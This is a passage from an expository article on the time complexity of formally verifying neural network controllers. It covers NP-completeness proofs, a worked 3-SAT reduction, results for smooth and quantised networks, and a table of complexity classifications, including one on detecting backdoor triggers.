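# The Time Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Network Controllers

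## Learned controllers, verification and running time: the basic terms

Formally verifying a neural network controller means trying to prove, by computation, that a machine steered by the network meets a stated requirement from every starting condition in a given range. A proof covers every run the range allows, usually infinitely many, but takes more computing time than a simulation, which covers one run at a time.

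A control engineer who has seen a program prove a small controller safe in a few seconds may want to know how long the proof will take for a controller ten times larger. Published timings are of limited help. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) ran six verification programs on twelve control problems. The table gives the time in seconds that three of the programs, CLIPPER (their own), OVERTVerify and CORA, needed for a proof on five of the problems.

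| Problem | Hidden neurons | State variables | Control steps | CLIPPER | OVERTVerify | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 layers of 20 | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 111 | 60.4 |
| Cart with rotating actuator | 3 layers of 100 | 4 | 20 | 0.7 | 984 | 2.0 |
| Unicycle model of a car | 1 layer of 500 | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 16,348 | 13.3 |
| Robot navigation 1 | 2 layers of 64 | 4 | 30 | 865.1 | unsupported | 265.1 |
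| Robot navigation 2 | 2 layers of 64 | 4 | 30 | 105.5 | unsupported | 7.4 |

The cart controller has three times as many neurons as the cruise controller. OVERTVerify takes nine times as long on it, while CORA takes one thirtieth of the time. These two rows don't show how running time grows with network size, because the physical system, the number of steps and the starting conditions also differ. The two navigation controllers are easier to compare because they have the same robot, task and layer sizes and differ only in training. One was trained in the standard way and the other adversarially, to withstand deliberately disturbed inputs. CORA takes about 36 times as long on the controller with standard training, so layer sizes alone don't determine the running time.

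### The network, the plant and the loop

A feedforward network passes numbers through a sequence of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function σ to the sum. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025), in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, write this as h = σ(w · h′ + b), where h′ is the list of the previous layer's outputs. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, σ(u) = max(0, u), which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. All layers except the last are hidden layers. The width of a layer is its number of neurons, and the depth of the network is its number of layers.

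A ReLU is on when its output is positive and off when its output is zero. The activation pattern of an input is which ReLUs are on and which are off. For a fixed pattern, each ReLU either outputs its input sum unchanged or outputs zero, so the whole network computes one linear function plus a constant. A ReLU network is therefore made up of flat pieces, and much of what follows depends on how many there are.

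A learned controller is a network that reads the state of a physical system and chooses the control input. The physical system is the plant. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, describe the two together with a pair of equations:

u(k) = N(x(k−1))
x(k) = P(x(k−1), u(k))

In a closed loop, the network N computes a control input u from the last state x, the plant P computes the next state from x and u, and the process repeats. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) notes that such systems are also called neural feedback loops or neural network control systems. In the cruise-control problem, the state holds the position, speed and acceleration of two cars. The network receives the follower's speed, the gap, the speed difference and two constants, and outputs an acceleration command. The plant equations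 then move both cars forward by a tenth of a second. The horizon is the number of rounds, here fifty, which cover five seconds.

Checking a network on its own is a different task from checking a closed loop. For the network alone, verification means checking whether every input in one region gives an output in another, for instance whether the controller always brakes when the gap is short. This covers a single pass through the network and leaves out the plant. The car can therefore crash because its brakes are weak even if the controller satisfies the rule, and breaking the rule does no harm in a state that the loop never reaches.

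The closed-loop question can sometimes become a question about one network. *BernBRS* (2026) does this without approximation for controllers with polynomial activations, when the plant is affine (linear plus a constant) at each step. Every control step adds the controller's hidden layers and one layer for the actuator's limits, so a controller with three hidden layers, run for 20 steps, becomes a network with 80 hidden layers. The cruise controller has 100 ReLUs, so the loop has 5,000 when unrolled over its 50 steps.

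### Specifications and verifiers

A specification defines the allowed inputs or starting states and the outputs or states that must always or must never follow. In the cruise-control problem, the leading car starts at a position between 90 and 110 and the follower between 10 and 11, and both speeds start within narrow ranges. The gap between the cars must never fall below 10 plus 1.4 times the follower's speed. Other specifications require the system to reach a target, such as the small box around the unicycle's goal.

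A verifier is a program that tries to prove a specification or to find a counterexample, which is an allowed input that violates it. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if it always reaches a definite answer, given enough time. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) lets a verifier answer "true", "false" or "unknown", and uses a weaker definition of completeness, which only requires the answer "true" for every true property. A program that searches for counterexamples and answers "true" whenever it finds none is complete under this definition, but it is not sound. Soundness normally applies to the network computed in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds its numbers, so its outputs can differ from the exact ones.

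The definition of completeness assumes that the verifier has enough time. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on one of the leading verifiers, describes a program that works under a budget, such as a time limit, and returns an inconclusive result when the budget runs out. In practice, a slow complete verifier can therefore return "unknown", just as an incomplete one can.

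The labels SAT and UNSAT, short for satisfiable and unsatisfiable, can also have opposite meanings in different papers. In *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network decisions, SAT means that a counterexample exists. In *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, SAT means that the specification holds.

### An example with two ReLUs

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each anywhere between −1 and 1, and one hidden layer of two ReLUs:

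h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
y = 2h₁ + h₂

Let y be a braking command, and suppose the brakes accept nothing above 5. The specification is y ≤ 5 for every allowed input.

The simplest form of bound propagation bounds each neuron separately, then uses those bounds to bound the output. The sum x₁ + x₂ is at most 2, so h₁ is at most 2. The same bound holds for h₂, so y is at most 2 × 2 + 2 = 6. This bound is correct, but it doesn't settle the question because 6 is more than 5. It is also looser than necessary, because h₁ = 2 needs x₂ = 1 while h₂ = 2 needs x₂ = −1, and no input does both. A verifier that stopped here would be sound but incomplete.

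Going through the activation patterns settles the matter. There are four.

| h₁ | h₂ | Inputs with this pattern | y on these inputs | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | 3x₁ + x₂ | 4, at (1, 1) |
| on | off | x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | 2x₁ + 2x₂ | 4, at (1, 1) |
| off | on | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | x₁ − x₂ | 2, at (1, −1) |
| off | off | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |

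Inputs on a border belong to two rows, but the formulas agree there. Each row is a linear program, which means maximising a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Computers can solve even large linear programs efficiently. The largest value in the table is 4, so the specification holds.

If the limit is 3 instead of 5, the first row alone refutes the specification, because the input (1, 1) gives y = 4, which anyone can check with a few additions. The proof for the limit of 5 needed all four rows.

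With n ReLUs, the table has up to 2ⁿ rows, or about 10³⁰ for the cruise controller's 100 ReLUs. Many rows may match no input. For example, three lines cut a plane into at most seven pieces, so with two inputs and three ReLUs in one layer, at least one of the eight patterns matches no input. Practical verifiers skip much of the table by using branch and bound, which splits the problem into parts and bounds each part until all are settled.

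### How running time grows

The time complexity of an algorithm describes how the number of steps it takes grows with the size of its input. A single timing contains no information about that. Suppose a verifier needs one second for a controller with 100 neurons. Three growth laws that all fit this measurement predict the following:

| Growth law | 100 neurons | 200 neurons | 1,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
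| Proportional to n | 1 second | 2 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Proportional to n³ | 1 second | 8 seconds | 17 minutes |
| Doubling with every 10 neurons | 1 second | 17 minutes | about 4 × 10¹⁹ years |

The first two laws are polynomial, meaning that the time grows like a fixed power of the size. The last is exponential. Theorists draw the main dividing line between polynomial and exponential growth. This distinction is coarse, since n²⁰ is polynomial yet impractical, but it holds regardless of hardware. In the same time, a machine a thousand times faster can handle ten times as many neurons under the cubic law, but only about 100 more under the doubling law.

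Complexity theorists usually state the worst case, meaning the longest time over all inputs of a given size. For verification, these inputs include networks built by hand to be as hard to verify as possible. An engineer cares more about the typical case, the time on networks that training produces. If the worst-case time grows slowly, that limits the time for every network, but fast growth shows only that some networks are hard to verify, and the engineer's controller may or may not resemble them.

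### P, NP and coNP

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time on every instance. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. Lance Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A program can check a list of 300 names by looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

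A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in NP, and P would equal NP. Whether P equals NP was still an open question in December 2026. Fortnow, like most of the field, believes the two classes differ. He also points out that even if P ≠ NP, solvers could work well on the problems people care about, and that P = NP could be true because of an algorithm too slow to use.

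Verification can be framed as either of two opposite questions, whether every allowed input satisfies the specification or whether some allowed input violates it. For ReLU networks, the second question is in NP because a violating input is itself the evidence, and checking it means running the network once. An input is a list of real numbers, which could have endless digits. But within one activation pattern, the violating inputs form a region with flat sides, and the coordinates of its corners are fractions of moderate length. So if any input violates the specification, one of moderate length does. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) rely on this small-witness property in *Iterated Narrow Networks*. It also covers a closed loop made by repeating one ReLU network, provided the checker has time to simulate every step.

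"Does every allowed input satisfy the specification?" is the same question as "Does some allowed input violate the specification?" with the answers swapped. It belongs to coNP, the class of questions for which every "no" has short, checkable evidence. An engineer wants the answer to be "yes", for which no short evidence is known in general. The obvious proof is the full table of patterns. Shorter proofs often exist, but if NP and coNP are different classes, as most theorists expect, some true specifications have no polynomial-length proof in any system whose proofs a program can check quickly. This is because the NP question is NP-complete and the coNP question is coNP-complete. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves both results for networks with a single input and at most four neurons per layer.

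The rules of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for network verifiers, reflect the asymmetry. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that the organisers generally do not know the right answers in advance. When two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must produce a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it.

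### Three meanings of "complexity"

Authors use the word for the difficulty of a problem, for the cost of an algorithm and for the seconds on a clock.

The difficulty of a problem concerns every algorithm that could solve it, including those nobody has invented. Calling a problem "NP-complete" describes its difficulty in this sense and does not give the running time for any particular program or controller.

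An algorithm's running time counts the steps one method takes, and another method may solve the same problem in fewer. Checking every pattern requires solving at most 2ⁿ linear programs. For networks with a single hidden layer, *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* gives a faster method that visits only the patterns that occur. The number of these patterns grows polynomially with the number of neurons when the number of inputs is fixed.

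Running time in seconds depends on the algorithm, the code, the instance and the machine. At VNN-COMP 2026, teams chose among machines that cost the same to rent. Ten of the thirteen tools ran on one with a graphics processor, and three on one with 64 virtual processor cores and no graphics processor. Li and colleagues report that their verifier handles tens of thousands of subproblems at the same time on a graphics processor. The number of subproblems can therefore grow a lot before the running time rises noticeably, and a curve of seconds against network size may look flat even while the amount of work is growing very quickly.

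### What counts as size

"Ten times larger" has no single meaning either. A running time can be stated in any of these quantities:

- The number of inputs, d. Even this can be ambiguous. The cruise controller depends on a state with six variables, its first layer turns them into five features, and two of the five are constants.
- The number of hidden neurons, n, and the number of layers, ℓ, of which ℓ − 1 are hidden. The same 300 neurons can form one wide layer or thirty narrow ones.
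- The length in bits of the whole problem description, N. Theorists use this measure when they define P and NP. It includes every digit of every weight, so N can grow while the architecture stays the same.
- The horizon. Writing "1,000,000 steps" takes seven digits, but simulating them takes a million runs of the network. Whether a theorem counts the digits or the steps changes what it claims.
- The dimension of the plant, meaning its number of state variables. A grid with ten cells per variable has 10,000 cells for the four-variable cart and 10¹² for a quadrotor with twelve. None of the six programs that Akinwande and colleagues timed could settle the quadrotor problem, though all six also failed on a spacecraft-docking problem with four variables.
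- The width of the input region, meaning how far each input may vary.

The last of these can determine the running time even though it does not change the network. In the two-ReLU example, both neurons are unstable over the full square of inputs, meaning that simple bounds cannot show either to be always on or always off. If x₁ is restricted to between 0.5 and 1, and x₂ to between −0.25 and 0.25, then x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are both at least 0.25, so both ReLUs are always on. Only one of the four patterns remains, y equals 3x₁ + x₂ throughout this smaller region, and a single linear program completes the proof.

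## How hard it is to verify one network in the worst case

Deciding whether some allowed input makes a single ReLU network violate its specification is NP-complete. The proof shows that the problem is in NP and that it is NP-hard.

### The problem, stated exactly

An instance consists of a network whose weights and biases are fractions, a list of linear inequalities that describes the allowed inputs, and another that describes the forbidden outputs. The question is whether some allowed input produces a forbidden output. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, call this problem NNReach. Inputs are real numbers, the network computes in exact arithmetic, and the size of an instance, N, is its length in bits.

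Real specifications often combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not". This makes little difference to the theory, because Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) show in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* how to move any such combination into the network. For example, if y₁ ≥ 0 and y₂ ≥ 0 must both hold, a new output −max(0, −y₁) − max(0, −y₂) is zero when they do and negative when either fails. The verifier then only has to decide whether that one output can reach zero. The number of extra neurons is proportional to the length of the specification.

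*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) uses a similarly simple version of the problem. The inputs fill a box, the network has one output g(x), and the specification is g(x) ≤ τ for a fixed threshold τ. A violation is an input with g(x) > τ.

### Why every violation has short evidence

A violating input of moderate length would serve as evidence, but Sälzer and Lange use the activation pattern instead, at one bit per ReLU. Checking a pattern takes three steps:

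1. Replace each ReLU h = max(0, z) by linear conditions. If the pattern has it on, these are z ≥ 0 and h = z. If the pattern has it off, they are z ≤ 0 and h = 0.
2. Add the equations that compute each z from the layer before, and the inequalities of the specification.
3. Solve the resulting linear program, whose length is proportional to that of the instance.

Any solution of the linear program contains a violating input. Conversely, every violating input has an activation pattern, and the linear program for that pattern has a solution. If the violation is a strict inequality such as g(x) > τ, the checker maximises g and compares the result with τ.

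In the earlier two-ReLU example with the limit lowered to 3, the evidence is two bits, "on, on".

If the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound, so does the number of activation patterns. Sälzer and Lange conclude that trying every pattern then takes polynomial time, however many inputs the network has. With 20 ReLUs, this means solving at most about a million linear programs.

Many verifiers use a related encoding, the mixed-integer program, which gives each ReLU a variable that must be 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, point out that this encoding would not work for this proof. The encoding needs a finite bound on every z, but NNReach allows specifications that leave the inputs unbounded. Practical specifications nearly always bound the inputs.

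### Turning a logic formula into a network

The hardness half of the proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses over true-or-false variables. Each clause joins three literals with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation, such as X₁ or ¬X₁. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. The reduction quickly turns any formula into a verification problem that has a violation exactly when such an assignment exists, so a fast verifier would also give a fast way to solve 3-SAT.

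Each variable X becomes a network input x between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The literal X has the value x, and ¬X has the value 1 − x. Because an input can also be ½, a network can't test satisfiability just by adding up each clause's three literals and capping the sum at 1. That score is right when every input is 0 or 1. But if every input is ½, every literal is also ½ and every clause sums to 3/2, so every clause gets the full score and every formula looks satisfiable.

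Soltanalian closes this loophole with four ReLUs per clause. If the literals of a clause have the values a, b and c, the clause contributes

⅔ · [max(0, a − ½) + max(0, b − ½) + max(0, c − ½)] − max(0, (a + b + c)/3 − ⅓)

and the output g is the sum over all m clauses. The first three ReLUs reward literals that lean towards true. The fourth takes back the surplus when more than one literal is true:

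| True literals in the clause | Reward | Surplus taken back | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

When every input is 0 or 1, g is one third of the number of satisfied clauses. If every input is ½, the three rewards are 0 and the fourth ReLU subtracts 1/6, so each clause contributes −1/6.

It remains to show that no other fractional input gains anything. Take the distance from each literal's value to the nearer of 0 and 1, and let D be the sum of these distances over the clause. Since max(0, a − ½) is half of |a − ½| + a − ½, the clause's contribution simplifies to

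min((a + b + c)/3, ⅓) − D/3.

Now round every input to 0 or 1, with ½ going up to 1.

- Suppose the rounded assignment satisfies the clause. The contribution was at most ⅓ before rounding, because D is never negative, and it is exactly ⅓ afterwards.
- Suppose it does not. Then all three literals round to 0, so each value equals its own distance and a + b + c = D. The contribution before rounding was min(D/3, ⅓) − D/3, which is never positive, and afterwards it is 0.

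Rounding never lowers the contribution of any clause. The maximum of g over the whole box is therefore

(m − u)/3,

where u is the smallest number of clauses that an assignment can leave unsatisfied.

Let the threshold τ be m/3 − 1/6. If the formula is satisfiable, then u is 0 and the maximum is m/3, which is above τ, so a violation exists. If the formula is unsatisfiable, then u is at least 1 and the maximum is at most m/3 − 1/3, which is below τ, so the specification holds. The network has a single hidden layer of 4m ReLUs, and a program can construct it quickly from the formula, which completes the reduction.

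Soltanalian also tested the identity on 18 random formulas with four to seven variables, whose networks had between 72 and 188 ReLUs. Each time, the maximum found by an optimisation solver agreed with (m − u)/3 to within 10⁻¹⁴.

### Eight clauses on three variables

A clause with three different variables rules out one eighth of all assignments, so an unsatisfiable formula made of such clauses needs at least eight of them. Eight are enough if they use the same three variables and include every combination of signs, from X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₃ to ¬X₁ ∨ ¬X₂ ∨ ¬X₃, where ∨ means "or". Each assignment then satisfies seven of the clauses and makes all three literals false in the eighth.

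So u is 1, and the maximum of g is 7/3. A satisfiable formula with eight clauses would give 8/3. The threshold lies halfway between them, at 5/2, and the specification g ≤ 5/2 holds. A few values show how g falls away from the corners of the box:

| Input | g |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1), or any other corner | 7/3, about 2.33 |
| (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) | 49/30, about 1.63 |
| (1, 1, ½) | 1 |
| (½, ½, ½) | −4/3 |

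Simple bound propagation already fails on this small network. All 32 ReLUs are unstable over the box. Each of the 24 reward ReLUs is at most ½, so bounding the neurons separately gives g ≤ ⅔ × 24 × ½ = 8, far above 5/2. There are up to 2³², or about four billion, activation patterns.

With only three inputs, though, there is a much shorter way to find the maximum. Each ReLU switches at a plane in three-dimensional space, and the maximum lies where three planes meet, counting the six faces of the box. The 38 planes give 8,436 possible sets of three. Soltanalian used this method to find exact maxima for randomly perturbed copies of the network.

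Replacing the clause X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₃ with a second copy of ¬X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₃ makes the network unsafe. Setting all variables to false now satisfies every clause, so the maximum rises to 8/3, and the input (0, 0, 0) violates the specification. The unsafe network has the same architecture as the safe one and differs from it in four of the 112 weights and biases.

Hard networks can also come from problems outside logic. Soltanalian describes a network that sums |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all the edges of a graph, using two ReLUs per edge. Its maximum over the unit box is the largest number of edges that any division of the nodes into two groups can cut, and finding that number is also NP-hard.

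### The first proof and its repair

The claim of NP-completeness comes from *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced one of the first verifiers for ReLU networks of useful size. The proof of membership in NP and the proof of NP-hardness, both in an appendix, each had a flaw.

To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues guess a violating input and run the network on it. They do not bound the number of digits in that input, so the check might take longer than polynomial time. The conclusion is still true because the small-witness property that Bournez, Cohen and Wurm rely on supplies the missing bound.

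The flaw in the hardness half was more serious. To force each input close to 0 or 1, Katz and colleagues add a gadget, a small piece of network, that computes

max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

for a very small ε, and they require the result to lie between 0 and ε. But at x = 2ε the result is 0, which the requirement allows. As Sälzer and Lange observe, every x between 0 and 1 passes for any ε up to ½, so the gadget excludes nothing. The eight-clause formula shows the damage. With all three inputs at ½, the original construction gives every clause the full score of 1 and the total is 8, exactly what a satisfying assignment would produce. The reduction therefore classes an unsatisfiable formula as satisfiable.

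Sälzer and Lange replace the gadget with max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½ and require it to equal 0. The expression equals |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. They note that Katz and colleagues had meanwhile published an extended version that repaired the hardness proof differently but left the membership proof unchanged.

The repaired construction also shows how little a network needs to be hard. In their journal version, Sälzer and Lange prove that NNReach stays NP-hard under any one of these restrictions, even if each inequality in the specification concerns a single input or output:

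- The network has one hidden layer and one output.
- All weights and biases come from just three values, −a, 0 and b, for any positive fractions a and b.
- Each ReLU receives only one input with a non-zero weight, provided the network may also contain neurons without an activation function.

In the one-layer case, a formula with d variables and m clauses becomes a network with 2d + m ReLUs, and the question is whether its output can be exactly d/2. A tiny change to one weight can flip the answer. Soltanalian instead uses a threshold with a margin of 1/6 on both sides, and a variant with a wider margin still works after random noise changes every weight.

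Sälzer and Lange conclude that we are unlikely to find practically relevant classes of networks that can be verified in polynomial time. Their theorems support this for classes that restrict only a network's layout or its weight values. Soltanalian lists other classes that the hardness results do not cover, including monotone networks, networks with a fixed number of inputs and networks with few unstable neurons.

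### What NP-completeness leaves open

An NP-complete problem can have many easy instances. Katz and colleagues ran Reluplex on 45 prototype aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 ReLUs. In the worst case, a network of that size produces 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, subproblems, but the team proved several properties because they could leave many of the ReLUs out of the search.

The theorem also does not prove that verification takes exponential time. Even if P and NP differ, the worst-case time could grow like n^(log n), which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than 2ⁿ. Ruling that out requires a stronger assumption, such as the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

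The theorem also doesn't show which measure of size makes verification slow. Soltanalian's reduction turns a formula with d variables and m clauses into a network with d inputs and 4m ReLUs, so both numbers grow with the formula. A family of one-layer networks can be hard to verify only if both grow. If the number of ReLUs is bounded, trying every activation pattern takes polynomial time, and if the number of inputs is bounded, so does trying every point where the planes meet.

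### Smooth activation functions

Changing the activation function can move the problem out of NP. But *Complexity of Reachability Problems in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2023) shows that the problem stays NP-complete for every nonlinear activation made of linear pieces with rational coefficients. The evidence is again a choice of piece for each neuron. If all activations are linear, the network is one linear function, and solving one linear program decides the problem.

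For any nonlinear polynomial activation, Wurm proves the problem complete for ∃ℝ, the class of problems reducible in polynomial time to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This class contains NP, and most theorists expect it to be larger. The extra power comes from operations such as squaring, which lets a network multiply two unknowns because xy is half of (x + y)² − x² − y². The network's only violating inputs may then be irrational numbers such as √2, which no finite list of digits can express exactly.

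Sigmoid and tanh, two S-shaped functions that many controllers use, involve the exponential function, and it is unclear whether any algorithm can verify every network that uses them. Isac and colleagues trace the difficulty to a question from the 1950s. Alfred Tarski had found an algorithm that decides every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and comparison, and he asked whether one still exists if the statements may also contain the exponential function.

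In one direction the link is simple. A sigmoid neuron y = eˣ/(eˣ + 1) is the same as the equation (eˣ + 1) · y = eˣ, so an algorithm for Tarski's problem would verify sigmoid networks too. The other direction has to recover multiplication and the exponential function from neurons. Isac and colleagues do this with the identity

σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(1 + x) = ln x, for x between 0 and 1,

where σ⁻¹ and tanh⁻¹ are the inverses of sigmoid and tanh. Once logarithms are available, multiplication follows from ln(ab) = ln a + ln b.

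The term ln(1 + x) needs a third, rarely used activation function, ln(max(0, x) + 1). The full equivalence therefore holds only for networks that may contain this function as well as sigmoid and tanh. For networks with only sigmoid and tanh, a positive answer to Tarski's question would give a verification algorithm, but a negative answer would not rule one out.

Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that the algorithm Tarski asked about exists if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement about exponentials and algebraic independence, is true. *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026) gives a new proof that assumes the same conjecture. Such an algorithm would not necessarily be fast. Wurm shows that exact verification is at least as hard as ∃ℝ for networks with exponential or various S-shaped activation functions.

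### Approximate answers

There may be no algorithm for verifying smooth networks exactly, but allowing a small error makes the problem solvable by a search through finitely many candidates. Bournez and colleagues define a version with tolerance δ. The verifier must answer "yes" if some input brings the output within δ of the forbidden region and "no" if every output stays more than 2δ away, and it may give either answer in between. This version is NP-complete for sigmoid, tanh and nearly all other common activations, even if no layer has more than six neurons, so the worst case is still as hard as for ReLU networks.

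An engineer might instead ask for the safe radius, meaning how far an input can move before the network's answer becomes wrong. Finding it exactly is at least as hard as verification, since anyone who knows the radius can tell whether a given ball around that input is safe. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng et al., 2018) shows that even a rough estimate is hard when distance is the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find the radius to within a factor of 0.99 ln n, where n is the number of neurons. For 1,000 neurons, that factor is about 6.8.

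### Number formats, counting and other architectures

Deployed networks often store each number in only a few bits, a practice called quantisation. Although a quantised network has only finitely many inputs, *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2021) proves that verifying one is PSPACE-hard when the specification can use operations on strings of bits. Isac and colleagues contrast this result with the NP-completeness of verifying the idealised network. PSPACE, which contains NP, is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. According to Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, later work by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer shows that the problem is PSPACE-complete for both fixed-point and floating-point arithmetic.

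If every number in a controller has eight bits and the specification is quick to evaluate, deciding whether a violating input exists is still in NP, because such an input is short and can be checked by running the network once. The problem goes beyond NP only when the specification describes very long strings of bits in compressed form.

Counting violations is harder than finding one. Marzari and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, show that counting them is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. Soltanalian's network makes this plausible, because the corners of the unit box where its output exceeds m/3 − 1/6 are exactly the satisfying assignments of the formula. Counting the unsafe corners therefore counts the satisfying assignments.

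Sälzer and Lange observe that the NP-completeness proof carries over to convolutional networks, which process images and consist of layers with piecewise linear functions. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, are different because their inputs can have any length. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2025) study whether a given transformer accepts at least one input. No algorithm can decide this for the idealised models that theorists usually study. An algorithm exists for transformers with fixed-width numbers, but in some settings the problem is hard for NEXPTIME, the counterpart of NP in which the evidence may be exponentially long.

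### Other properties of a network

Wurm gives a rule that explains many of these classifications. A formula with only addition, comparison and multiplication by fixed numbers can describe everything a ReLU network computes, and its length is proportional to the size of the network. Eduardo Sontag proved in 1985 that the difficulty of a question about such a formula depends on how "there is" and "for every" alternate in it. "There is an input that violates the specification" uses one "there is", so it belongs to NP. The guess-a-pattern argument is this simplest case of the theorem. "Every input satisfies the specification" belongs to coNP. A question with two alternating parts belongs one level higher, in Σ₂P if it starts with "there is" and in Π₂P if it starts with "for every".

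Several useful properties can be stated with a single universal quantifier ("for every"). Wurm shows that it is coNP-complete to check whether two ReLU networks compute the same function, whether an output always increases with a given input, or whether an output is independent of a private part of the input.

A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes the network misbehave on every input it is added to. Wurm proves that deciding whether such a trigger exists is Σ₂P-complete if the trigger takes its values from a finite set. Under the standard assumption that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse, a polynomial number of calls to an ordinary verifier therefore cannot decide whether a trigger exists.

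In *Computational Complexity of Soundness Verification for Neural Networks*, Sirri (2025) finds that checking the soundness of a network trained to solve 3-SAT is Π₂P-complete. Sirri calls such a network sound if every formula it accepts has a satisfying assignment, even if it rejects some satisfiable formulas.

Sontag's theorem does not apply if the weights are uncertain, for instance because of faulty memory or analogue hardware. The formula then contains products of unknown weights and unknown signals. Wurm proves that finding a violation becomes ∃ℝ-complete, even for networks that have no activation functions and whose weights vary only within narrow ranges. A single linear program can verify the same networks if their weights are fixed.

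The minimisation problem is to find how small a network can become without changing what it computes. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) lists as open whether this problem is Π₂P-complete for piecewise linear activations.

| Problem | Difficulty | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Find a violation in a ReLU network | NP-complete | Sälzer and Lange |
| The same, with any other activation made of linear pieces | NP-complete | Wurm, 2023 |
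| The same, with a non-linear polynomial activation | ∃ℝ-complete | Wurm, 2023 |
| The same, with sigmoid, tanh and ln(max(0, x) + 1), exactly | An algorithm exists only if Tarski's problem has one | Isac and colleagues |
| The same, with sigmoid or tanh and a tolerance δ | NP-complete | Bournez and colleagues |
| Estimate the safe radius to within a factor of 0.99 ln n | Not in polynomial time unless P = NP | Weng and colleagues |
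| Verify a quantised network against a specification on bit strings | PSPACE-hard | Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić |
| Count the violations | #P-complete | Marzari and colleagues |
| Decide whether a transformer accepts any input | No algorithm; NEXPTIME-hard in some settings with fixed-width numbers | Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange |
| Check that two ReLU networks are equivalent | coNP-complete | Wurm, 2026 |
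| Find a backdoor trigger with values from a finite set | Σ₂P-complete | Wurm, 2026 |
| Find a violation when the weights are uncertain | ∃ℝ-complete | Wurm, 2026 |
| Check that a network for 3-SAT accepts no unsatisfiable formula | Π₂P-complete | Sirri |

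## How running time depends on inputs, neurons and layers

NP-completeness describes a problem's difficulty only in terms of its length in bits. An engineer usually also knows the controller's dimensions, such as four inputs and a single layer of 300 ReLUs. If the number of inputs d and the number of layers ℓ are fixed, verification takes polynomial time in the number of neurons. But the exponent grows with d and ℓ, and under a standard assumption no algorithm avoids this growth in the worst case.

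### Counting the regions of one hidden layer

Each ReLU in the first hidden layer switches at a line if the network has two inputs, a plane if it has three and a hyperplane if it has more. The hyperplanes of a layer cut the input space into regions, each with its own activation pattern, so a verifier that visits every region covers every pattern an input can produce.

For two inputs, the regions are easy to count by drawing the lines one at a time. The n-th line crosses each earlier line at most once, so the n − 1 earlier lines cut it into at most n pieces. Each piece splits one existing region in two, so the n-th line adds at most n regions. Starting from one region, n lines therefore give at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + n). In three dimensions, the earlier planes cut the new plane along lines, so the number of added regions is the two-dimensional count for n − 1 lines. Repeating this argument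 for each dimension gives the bound

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

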